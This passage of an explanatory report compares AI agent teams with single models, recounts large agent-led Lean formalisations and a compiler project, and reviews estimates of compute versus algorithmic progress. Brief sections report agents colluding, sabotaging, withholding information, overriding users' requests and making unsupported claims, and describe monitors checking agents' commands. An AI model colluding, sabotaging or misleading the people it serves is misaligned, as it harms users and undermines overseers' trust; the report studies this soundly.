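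The results may conflict because the tasks differ. On GAIA, agents can look up facts with tools, and an orchestrator can plan the search. On MMLU-Pro, a model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining, and copies of a small model all lack the same knowledge.

Studies also disagree about where a team most needs a strong model. On GAIA, the orchestrator's ability mattered more than the sub-agents'. In Kim and colleagues' web-research tests, strong sub-agents under a weak orchestrator did better than the reverse. Wunderlich and colleagues found a larger difference in the same direction. Their team scored 69.6% when the 70-billion-parameter model wrote the drafts and the small model merged them, compared with 52.9% when the roles were reversed.

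A stronger model probably helps most in the role that does the hardest part of the work. A model that merges drafts can't supply knowledge that is missing from all of them, while an agent that only runs a search needs good instructions more than deep knowledge. On *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in changing environments, the strength of both the lead model and the sub-agents mattered. With sub-agents based on Anthropic's Claude, a team scored 16.2% when Llama 4 Maverick led it and 29.3% when Claude did.

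Combining strong and weak models to save money can also make a team perform worse. On web research, centralised teams of GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5-nano scored 19% to 21%, depending on which model led, while a centralised team of only GPT-5 scored 34%.

### Long searches

Teams have another advantage when they can test their work and share the results. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Meta for machine-learning competitions. Each agent runs experiments on its own graphics processor (GPU). A shared database stores every program the agents have written and its score on hidden test data. Whenever an agent is free, it receives one or two of the better programs and tries to improve or combine them.

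The researchers ranked the results against human competitors in 30 contests. With the same total GPU-hours, eight agents finished ahead of one, and their lead grew from 3.1 percentile points at 24 GPU-hours to 5.2 at 96 and 7.5 at 144. The 3.1-point lead is smaller than the standard error of either score.

Eight agents did much better than one only when they shared their programs. Eight agents that always started from scratch reached the 65th percentile after 72 hours, while one agent on a single GPU reached the 64th. Eight agents that shared their programs reached the 76th.

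Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a law to the results, with N for the number of agents and t for hours of running time:

g = 0.973 × log₁₀(2.631t + 1) × log₁₀(4.854N + 1)

percentile = 100 × g ÷ (g + 1)

The law explains 98% of the variation among teams of one, two, four and eight agents. It also implies a best team size for any fixed number of GPU-hours, B. Setting N × t equal to B and maximising g gives:

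N ≈ √(0.54 × B)

The estimated best team size is about four agents for 24 GPU-hours and about nine for 144. When the budget quadruples, the number of agents should only double, and each agent should run for twice as long. The team never had more than eight agents, so estimates for larger teams are extrapolations. The GPU-hours cover only the experiments, not the extra cost of running the language model behind the agents.

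A team can do worse than agents working separately, even when it can check its work perfectly. In *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), agents had to write programs along with proofs that the programs were correct, which the proof checker Lean then tested. In one approach, up to 16 agents attempted each problem separately, and one valid proof was enough. In the other, a team split the proof into smaller claims and gave them to different agents. If an agent decided that a claim couldn't be proved, the team changed the program.

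| Model | Separate agents (up to 512 turns) | Team (up to 1,024 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% |

The separate agents beat the teams with three of the four models, although the teams could take twice as many turns. Only Gemini 3 Pro's team overtook its separate agents. The separate agents were especially efficient at small budgets. Separate attempts are unusually effective when a verifier as reliable as Lean checks them. The team showed more promise on complicated sorting programs, where it kept making progress over hundreds of model calls, but Gloeckle and colleagues describe this evidence as anecdotal.

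### When teams win

The most important condition for a team to beat a single model is that its agents can do useful work without waiting for one another. Financial research meets this condition, but crafting in Minecraft doesn't. Whether software does depends on the task. A typical SWE-bench task is one repair in one program, so there is little work to divide, while a large new program may have many parts that different agents can write.

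Agents also need to recognise good work and pass it on. Meta's agents could do this because every program had a score. Without such a score, a persuasive mistake can spread from one agent to the rest, especially if they are copies of the same model.

A team can beat a single agent only if the compute budget is large enough that the single agent has begun to run out of useful work. Below that point, the compute used to split the work and read messages outweighs the benefit. For Llama 3.1, self-consistency levelled off at around ten answers, while mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest budget tested. A reasoning model would probably level off at a larger budget.

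Agents don't always cooperate, even on tasks that suit a team. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a test in which every agent was told to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping the others. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped reduce this, and clear rules for communication roughly doubled the results of models that had tried to cooperate but done it badly.

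### Do better models need teams less?

Kim and colleagues argue that teams stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of a task's problems. Their results for individual models fit this claim well. The table groups nine models by how well they did alone and averages the scores of all four kinds of team.

| Benchmark and group | Number of models | Alone | In teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, below 45% alone | 3 | 20% | 35% |
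| SWE-bench Verified, 45% or more alone | 6 | 68% | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench, below 45% alone | 6 | 24% | 27.5% |
| Terminal-Bench, 45% or more alone | 3 | 55% | 39% |

GPT-5-nano repaired 5% of the programs alone and 25% to 35% in teams, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 75% alone and at most 70% in teams. However, each score comes from only 20 problems and could be off by about 20 points. Some models will have scored low alone through bad luck and would tend to score higher on any second test, with or without a team. Grouping the models by their solo scores therefore exaggerates how much more the weaker ones gain from teams.

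The 45% figure itself is uncertain. It comes from two terms in the formula, which make the benefit of more agents proportional to:

0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's score, in standard deviations above average)

This reaches zero at a threshold of 0.17 standard deviations above average, or about 45%. But the 95% range for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second number is exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below average to 0.66 above. The second number also stops being statistically significant after correcting either for the many effects tested or for similarities between results from the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but the term that stays significant after both corrections is the single agent's score by itself, which shows only that teams tend to do well on the tasks that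 single agents do well on.

Other studies mostly support a weaker version of the claim. On *Gaia2*, teamwork helped the weaker Llama 4 Maverick, but the extra work of coordination may cancel the gains for models trained to carry out long tasks alone. In the program-proving tests, the only model that did better in a team was the one that scored lowest on its own. When Tran and Kiela tested several generations of Gemini with no limit on thinking, newer models did better both alone and in sequential teams, but the teams never gained a consistent lead over single models.

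How much a team helps seems to depend more on how well the model does on the particular task than on how capable it is in general. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have the same score on a general index of ability. On web research, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The best of four teams will look good partly by chance, but that applies to all three models.

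Kim and Liu (2026), two members of the same project, write in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* that smarter models "accelerate" the need for teams. This may be consistent with the threshold, because a better model no longer needs help with old tasks, but people then give it harder ones on which it often fails alone. If those tasks are longer and have more separate parts, teams could remain useful however good single models become. If they are hard because every step depends on the one before, a developer would do better to spend the money on one stronger model, or on letting it think for longer.

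## What have large teams of AI agents achieved, and at what cost?

In 2026, teams of dozens of agents wrote computer-checked versions of two famous mathematical proofs, one in 11 days and the other in 24. Mathematicians had expected the first to take years. Both jobs were far larger than any task in the controlled comparisons of teams with single models. They also suit teams unusually well, because they split into thousands of small pieces and a program can check each one.

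### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It is 129 pages long and relies on a lot of earlier work. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean and filling in the steps that a human author leaves out, so that a computer can check every step. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led an effort to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, with a five-year grant of £1 million.

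A small team at Anthropic set Claude agents to work on the problem on 7 August 2026, and the agents finished on 17 August. Dozens of them worked in parallel, running an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They wrote about 6 billion tokens and 13 million lines of Lean. The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems, so each took about 200,000 tokens on average. That is only about one and a half times the longest answer Microsoft AI allowed its reasoning model in training, so one model could reasonably handle a typical piece of the proof.

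Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. According to *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, the agents forgot which results depended on which and duplicated work.

Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that its researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain why agents that edit a shared set of files get in each other's way. When one agent changes a file, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, and in large teams the queue for merging changes becomes the bottleneck. Prove2Me avoids this by storing each theorem's statement separately from its proof. Work on a hard theorem then goes like this:

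1. An agent writes several simpler statements and proves that the theorem follows from them.
2. The platform adds any statements that still need a proof to a shared graph.
3. Other agents look up these open statements and either prove them or split them again.
4. When every statement beneath a theorem has a proof, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

An agent can use a statement before anyone has proved it, so agents don't have to wait for earlier parts to be finished. Finished results also make later ones quicker to prove. In one case, the agents estimated that a step would take weeks, but an agent finished it in two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because a proof it had written a few days earlier already contained the hard part.

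People gave the agents very little direction. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the goal. However, the agents built on a lot of human work. They followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, used Mathlib (Lean's main library of proved mathematics), and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects, one of them Buzzard's. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, notes that the agents took an older route than the modern proof he is formalising.

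### How the agents checked their work

Lean rejects a faulty proof, but it can't stop an agent from spending hours trying to prove something false. So other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, but these reviews still caught several false statements. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing about one case only in general terms, and another agent found a counterexample by working through that case. The reviews didn't have to be perfect, because an error they missed would waste time but could not get into the finished proof.

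Prove2Me checks each proof separately, so the team also had to check that the proofs worked together. They recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, built them as a single project and ran two independent checking tools. One tool also confirmed that the agents had proved the intended theorem, which matters because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of statements that AI systems had proved, in which only about 43% faithfully expressed the original mathematics. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people needed to check only the statement of the final theorem. A badly worded intermediate theorem can't make the final one false, because Lean checks every step between them.

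Splitting the work so finely caused a lot of repetition. By Claude's own assessment, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and about a fifth of all the lines are copies. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The proof is correct, but mathematicians would find it hard to read or reuse, and Mathlib would not accept it in its present form.

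### What the proof cost

Anthropic published the number of tokens but not the cost in dollars. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* multiplied the 6 billion output tokens by Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million and got $300,000, or about $10 per theorem. The true cost could be higher or lower, because Anthropic's cost per token is below the price it charges customers, but the estimate leaves out the text that the agents read.

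The comparison with Buzzard's £1 million is loose, because his project aims to produce a library that people can read, maintain and build on, and its first phase doesn't include a full proof.

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run with 1,000 agents. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first run, without Prove2Me or steering by a researcher. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, and they all used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. The team wrote a third as many tokens as the first team, and its proof was a seventh as long. Its tokens would cost about $100,000 at Fable 5.1's price.

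The larger team explains only part of this result. Its agents also ran a newer model, an early version of Fable 5.2, and received a list of 59 intermediate milestones, the definitions those milestones use, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. Finding good milestones is a large part of the work. Still, the run shows that a team can use more compute to finish a job like this faster, even with hundreds of agents.

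A team of 1,000 agents also needs more equipment and supervision. A single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart. Anthropic therefore gave each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine. People can't watch that many agents, so one program checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another reviewed the agents' actions.

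### The classification of finite simple groups

In mathematics, groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem lists every finite simple group. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to put the proof into Lean. The Lean version is 43.1 million lines long, more than three times the length of the first Fermat proof.

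People were much more involved than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. If all of them had worked on all 24 days, their time would equal about two years of daily work by one person. The agents also started from a blueprint, a plan of the whole proof with 108 milestones. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports that the system divided these into about 380 smaller tasks.

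The published proof contained errors, so the agents couldn't simply translate it into Lean. Most were slips such as misprints and missing assumptions, but 34 were more serious. The largest was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Repairing it took a different approach and a new result in group theory, which, according to 虎嗅网, came out of work with the mathematicians Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. Lean checks every step, even in a published proof, which made these gaps hard to miss.

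### A compiler for $20,000

Early in 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini used 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. TeamDay's *Anthropic* reports that the project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

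According to Anthropic, the agents divided the work by adding a small text file to a shared folder for each task they claimed. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that managed the shared code made the second agent choose a different one.

This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the kernel, because the kernel is one big job. According to an unofficial copy of Anthropic's account, they all kept running into the same bugs. Carlini solved this by compiling a random part of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the new one. If the kernel then worked, the bugs weren't in the files the new compiler had compiled. The agents could now look for bugs in different files at the same time.

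The compiler agents read nearly 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, or about 14 tokens read for every one written. Only about half a year later, the first Fermat team wrote 43 times as many tokens. If it read tokens in the same proportion, it read more than 80 billion, and the $300,000 estimate includes none of them.

### Could one agent have done it?

| Project | Agents | Time | Lines of code | What checked the work |
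|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | 100,000 | Tests and comparison with GCC |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million | Lean |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million | Lean |
| Finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million | Lean |

In each project, agents could finish many parts separately, and a program could check whether each part was right. The agents also had either a published proof or an existing compiler to guide them. Much research and business work has neither such a guide nor a reliable check, so these projects' success is weak evidence that a thousand agents could run a company or develop a new scientific theory.

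Anthropic's accounts of the August project don't include a test of a single agent with the same budget, so we don't know whether the team got more out of its 6 billion tokens than one agent would have. A single agent would certainly have been slower, because writing that many tokens at 100 a second would take almost two years.

With no deadline, the question is harder to answer. A single agent would repeat less work and have no messages to read. But it couldn't fit millions of lines in its context window, so it would have to work in many sessions and rely on written records of its work. It would need something like Prove2Me's graph almost as much as the team did. At this scale, one agent working for two years isn't very different from a team whose members take turns.

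Smaller projects suggest that a team doesn't have to be large. Chen and colleagues cite a project in which a single coding agent formalised point-set topology, a basic part of mathematics, in about 130,000 lines, 1% of the length of the first Fermat proof. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, a result about sums of three prime numbers, in three days. Chen and colleagues also describe projects with tens of thousands of agents and budgets of at least $10,000 each, one of which formalised a 500-page textbook in about a week.

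Compute alone wasn't enough for the August project, whose first attempts failed. The later success came mainly from a better way of organising the work, which is a new method but not a new architecture. The Next Web argues that only the coordination platform changed between failure and success, but Anthropic also built new software to run the agents. By November, a newer model could manage with an ordinary database, although it started with the milestones and lemmas.

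### How teams go wrong

Large teams can fail even when every member is capable. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. Agents worked together efficiently when they could treat one another as tools, making a clear request and getting back a clear result. They had more trouble working as long-term colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Prove2Me let the Fermat agents avoid much of this difficulty, because an agent could use another's theorem without negotiating with anyone.

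Agents in a team may also leave problems for others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens in groups of people, because each person feels less need to act when somebody else could. If agents behave the same way, adding more of them won't automatically lead to more checking. Assigning particular agents to check might help. In the Fermat project, reviewing was part of the agents' work, and Lean caught whatever the reviewers missed.

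Other problems arise when agents work for different people. For *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four environments in which simulated users shared a resource, such as a compute budget, a codebase or money for a group food order. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, either giving each user a separate agent or having one agent serve the whole group. The group did worse with separate agents in all four environments.

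Agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, depending on the model and the environment. A single agent probably has an advantage in this experiment because it receives everyone's requests directly and can weigh them against each other. The experiment is therefore better evidence about agents with different users than about a team with one shared goal, like those that wrote the proofs.

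When agents shared a budget, they did better with a designated leader and clearly stated priorities. Paliskara and colleagues stopped agents from placing group food orders before reading their messages. Changing this one rule fixed more of the failed orders than using more compute to run them again.

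## Did past gains come from scale or from new methods?

More compute explains half or more of the improvement in the best language models between 2023 and early 2025. Better methods and data explain most of the fall in the compute needed to match an existing result. The two causes are hard to separate, because the most valuable methods work best at large scale and researchers need a lot of compute to find them.

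### Measuring a better method

If a developer once needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss and now needs 10²³, the compute efficiency gain is 10. The developer's "effective compute" is the compute it uses multiplied by this gain, or the amount the old methods would have needed for the same result. A developer that uses five times as much compute as last year, with methods three times as efficient, has increased its effective compute 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the added compute accounts for 59% of that growth.

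Nobody retrains hundreds of old models to measure this, so researchers usually infer the gains from published results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and their scores at predicting two standard collections of text. They took the Chinchilla formula and assumed that each parameter and each token of text became more useful every year:

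effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

effective text = D × e^(b × years)

Fitting a and b to the data showed that the compute needed for a fixed loss had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. Extended back to 2014, the trend implies that better methods were worth about 22,000 times as much compute. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it supplied more than half of the growth in effective compute:

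ln 1,000,000 ÷ ln (1,000,000 × 22,000) ≈ 13.8 ÷ 23.8 ≈ 0.58

Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of models and estimated how much each factor contributed to the improvement from one to the other. A better method lowers the loss by a different amount in a small model than in a large one, so they averaged each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been introduced. The LSTM in the table was the leading kind of recurrent network before the transformer.

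| Comparison | More parameters and text | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Early recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| Early recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |

Across all such comparisons, scale accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement. But developers tended to adopt new methods and build larger models at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate statistically. None of the 231 models matched an older one with anything close to 22,000 times less compute. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that correcting this assumption might cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of its value, and called the criticism "potentially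 quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain

If methods became 22,000 times as efficient, researchers should be able to find the improvements that together account for the gain. Gundlach and colleagues tried to do this with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. They replaced one part of a small modern transformer with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The parts included the way the network marks each token's position and the rule that adjusts the parameters during training.

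Most of these changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The separate savings, including the one from replacing the LSTM with a transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes in one model, they saved only a factor of 7.9, because the effects partly overlap. Multiplying that by published estimates for mixture-of-experts (2), better data (3) and better ways of dividing text into tokens (1.6) gives a total of about 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

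The researchers then repeated the comparison at many sizes. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and assumed that no model could get below a loss of 1.9. The remaining loss fell as a power of compute, C:

transformer: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster, so its advantage depends on the scale at which we measure it. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor that grows in proportion to:

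C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

An LSTM needs more compute than a transformer to perform equally well, and the ratio grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. But a transformer without the refinements made since 2017 scaled almost as well as a modern one, so those refinements save about the same proportion of compute at every size.

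Switching from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text to Chinchilla's also matters more at large scale. The two rules lead to similar models at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested. The models differ more as budgets grow, so a developer that follows the older rule wastes more and more of its compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023:

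| Change | Compute efficiency gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the others | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The transformer and the Chinchilla rule together make up 88% of the reconstructed gain, and the total is within a factor of seven of the 22,000-fold estimate. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes together would reduce the compute needed by only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected from Moore's law over ten years.

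On this account, much of the apparent steady progress in methods was the growing benefit of two older methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only made them larger until 2025, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold, the usual estimates would show a tenfold improvement in methods over those years, even though the methods had not changed.

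The choice of baseline can even determine whether efficiency appears to improve at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

### A long way from 29 million parameters

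The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352-fold figure depends on extending the curves by about five powers of ten, which turns a small error in the slopes into a large one in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule still accounted for most of it.

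The slopes could also be wrong because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers well, while hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. With equally careful tuning, LSTMs might scale better than they did here. Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at only 7.2-fold, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7, probably because their formula attributes the later growth of the transformer's advantage to the passage of time.

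The 3.7-fold figure assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, which nobody can check for many models. It also relies on the published Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues corrected. The experiments are good evidence that some gains grow with scale, but much weaker evidence of how large those gains were by 2023.

The finding only partly supports the claim that cheaper compute will be enough. The largest gain came from a new architecture, the transformer, and matching it by scaling up LSTMs would have been too expensive. But developers have had the transformer since 2017, and most of its benefit came later, as they scaled it up. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on another such change, because the smaller refinements added so little.

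### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied models closer to the ones people use. They collected training compute and MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and adjusted the scores for lucky guesses. Then they fitted this regression:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + release period + developer + remainder

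The log-odds of a score p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, which multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so with ten times the compute its odds become 2.2 to 1:

2.2 ÷ (1 + 2.2) ≈ 69%

Another tenfold increase in compute would raise the score to about 83%. The release period captures progress shared by all developers, the developer term captures each company's own methods, and the remainder captures differences between individual models. Shared progress between the first and last periods had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. Most companies' models also did better than small developers' models that used the same compute, an advantage equivalent to as much as 61 times more compute. Even within one company, a model near the top of the range used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the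 bottom.

The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best of the last period, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. The regression divides this difference as follows.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

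More compute accounts for more than 100% of the improvement. Looking at each model's score separately, Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. They summarise this as 80% to 90% for leading models.

These shares are probably too high. The figure for GPT-4.5's training compute comes from an outside estimate and works out to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly eight times what xAI used for Grok 3. If OpenAI used a tenth of the estimated amount, compute's contribution falls from +2.9 to +2.1, and GPT-4.5's oddly low remainder shrinks from −1.3 to −0.5.

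The regression also assumes that ten times the compute helps small and large models equally. Mertens and colleagues ran it on only the 61 largest models from major developers, a small sample but the one that matters most for this question. In that sample, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 instead of 0.79, and the shared gain implied by the coefficients rose to about 51-fold. With that slope and the lower estimate for GPT-4.5, more compute explains about half of the improvement since Llama 2.

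The 7.5-fold shared gain is also uncertain. It averages about 3.5-fold a year over the roughly 20 months between the midpoints of the two periods, but the whole gain had appeared by the middle period, and the estimate for the last period is slightly lower. Many of the 809 models are modified versions of the same 211 base models, so the data contain far fewer than 809 independent training runs.

Compute matters much less among smaller models. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. A later model matched its score with a fiftieth of the compute. The company's own methods and progress shared across the field contributed about equally to that reduction.

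The data end in March 2025, before most reasoning models came out, and Mertens and colleagues left out ten early ones, including o1. With those ten included, training compute accounted for less of the progress among the most capable models, though it was still the largest factor. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of how developers improve their models, so methods would probably account for more of the gains in a similar study of 2026 models.

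### Better networks or better text?

All these studies count better training text as a better method. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effect of better text from that of other methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They then trained small models using combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

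Using the 2025 text instead of the 2019 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, while using the 2025 recipe instead of the 2019 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. The old text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The new text came from a far larger sweep of the web, filtered by a model trained to pick out text that improves performance. Multiplying the two gains gives 44-fold, but when Patel and Han changed both the text and the recipe, they measured a gain of only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. As in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, measuring improvements one at a time makes them look bigger than they are.

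Experiments on small models may overstate the value of good text, because small models have little capacity to spare for bad text. Patel and Han expect large models to cope better with a mixture of the two, and they point out that strict filtering leaves too little text for a large run. They also think the 3.7-fold figure understates the gain from the recipes. Many of those changes keep training from breaking down in large models or let developers use more chips at once, and neither benefit shows up in a small experiment.

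Epoch AI's article also attributes most of the progress to data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, and if efficiency rose tenfold each year, the newer model's methods would be a million times as efficient. The two models' designs don't differ nearly enough to explain that. Meanwhile, developers have been spending billions of dollars on data, including examples written by experts and tasks for reinforcement learning. One data supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

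Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, makes the gains from new methods look bigger than they are. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger BERT model's ability with 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually don't count the compute used to train the larger model, so they attribute to new methods some progress that comes partly from scale.

Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is less convinced that data explains most of the gains. In a public contest, entrants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss, on fixed text, as fast as possible. They have improved efficiency by the equivalent of about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, without better data. Gundlach estimates that higher-quality text improved efficiency about 2- to 4-fold in total over a similar period, and that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much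 more cheaply by using more text and repeating it less. But entrants tuned their methods to this one contest, and some of their tricks won't work on larger models.

### Sixteen-fold to sixty-fold a year

Estimates based on recent models and broader tests are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each score on a general index of ability, it took the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to estimate how quickly the compute needed fell. The median line falls 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the scores the author considered most informative falls 60-fold a year.

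"Catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Unlike the first developer to reach that level, a developer that is catching up can distil the leader's model, copy the leader's published methods and train on text aimed at known tests.

The lines are also based on few models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points alone would show efficiency growing more than 200 million-fold (5¹²) a year. The MIRI author guessed that efficiency would grow 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

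In the Epoch AI article, Ho guesses that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, when training after pretraining is included. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got 2.5-fold a year, based mainly on the fall in compute needed to run models rather than train them.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
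|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025, newer text and recipes | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach | GPT-2-sized models, fixed text, 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction for 2012–2023, mostly without data | 2.1-fold |
| Tadepalli | Pooled, mainly running models | 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress, 2022–2025 | About 3.5-fold |
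| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different things. The lowest figures are for small models or exclude data, while the highest include reinforcement learning, distillation and targeted training for the tests. The rates at the bottom of the table are useful for predicting when a small company will match today's best model, but they are little help in predicting how fast the best model itself will improve.

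### What should count as a method?

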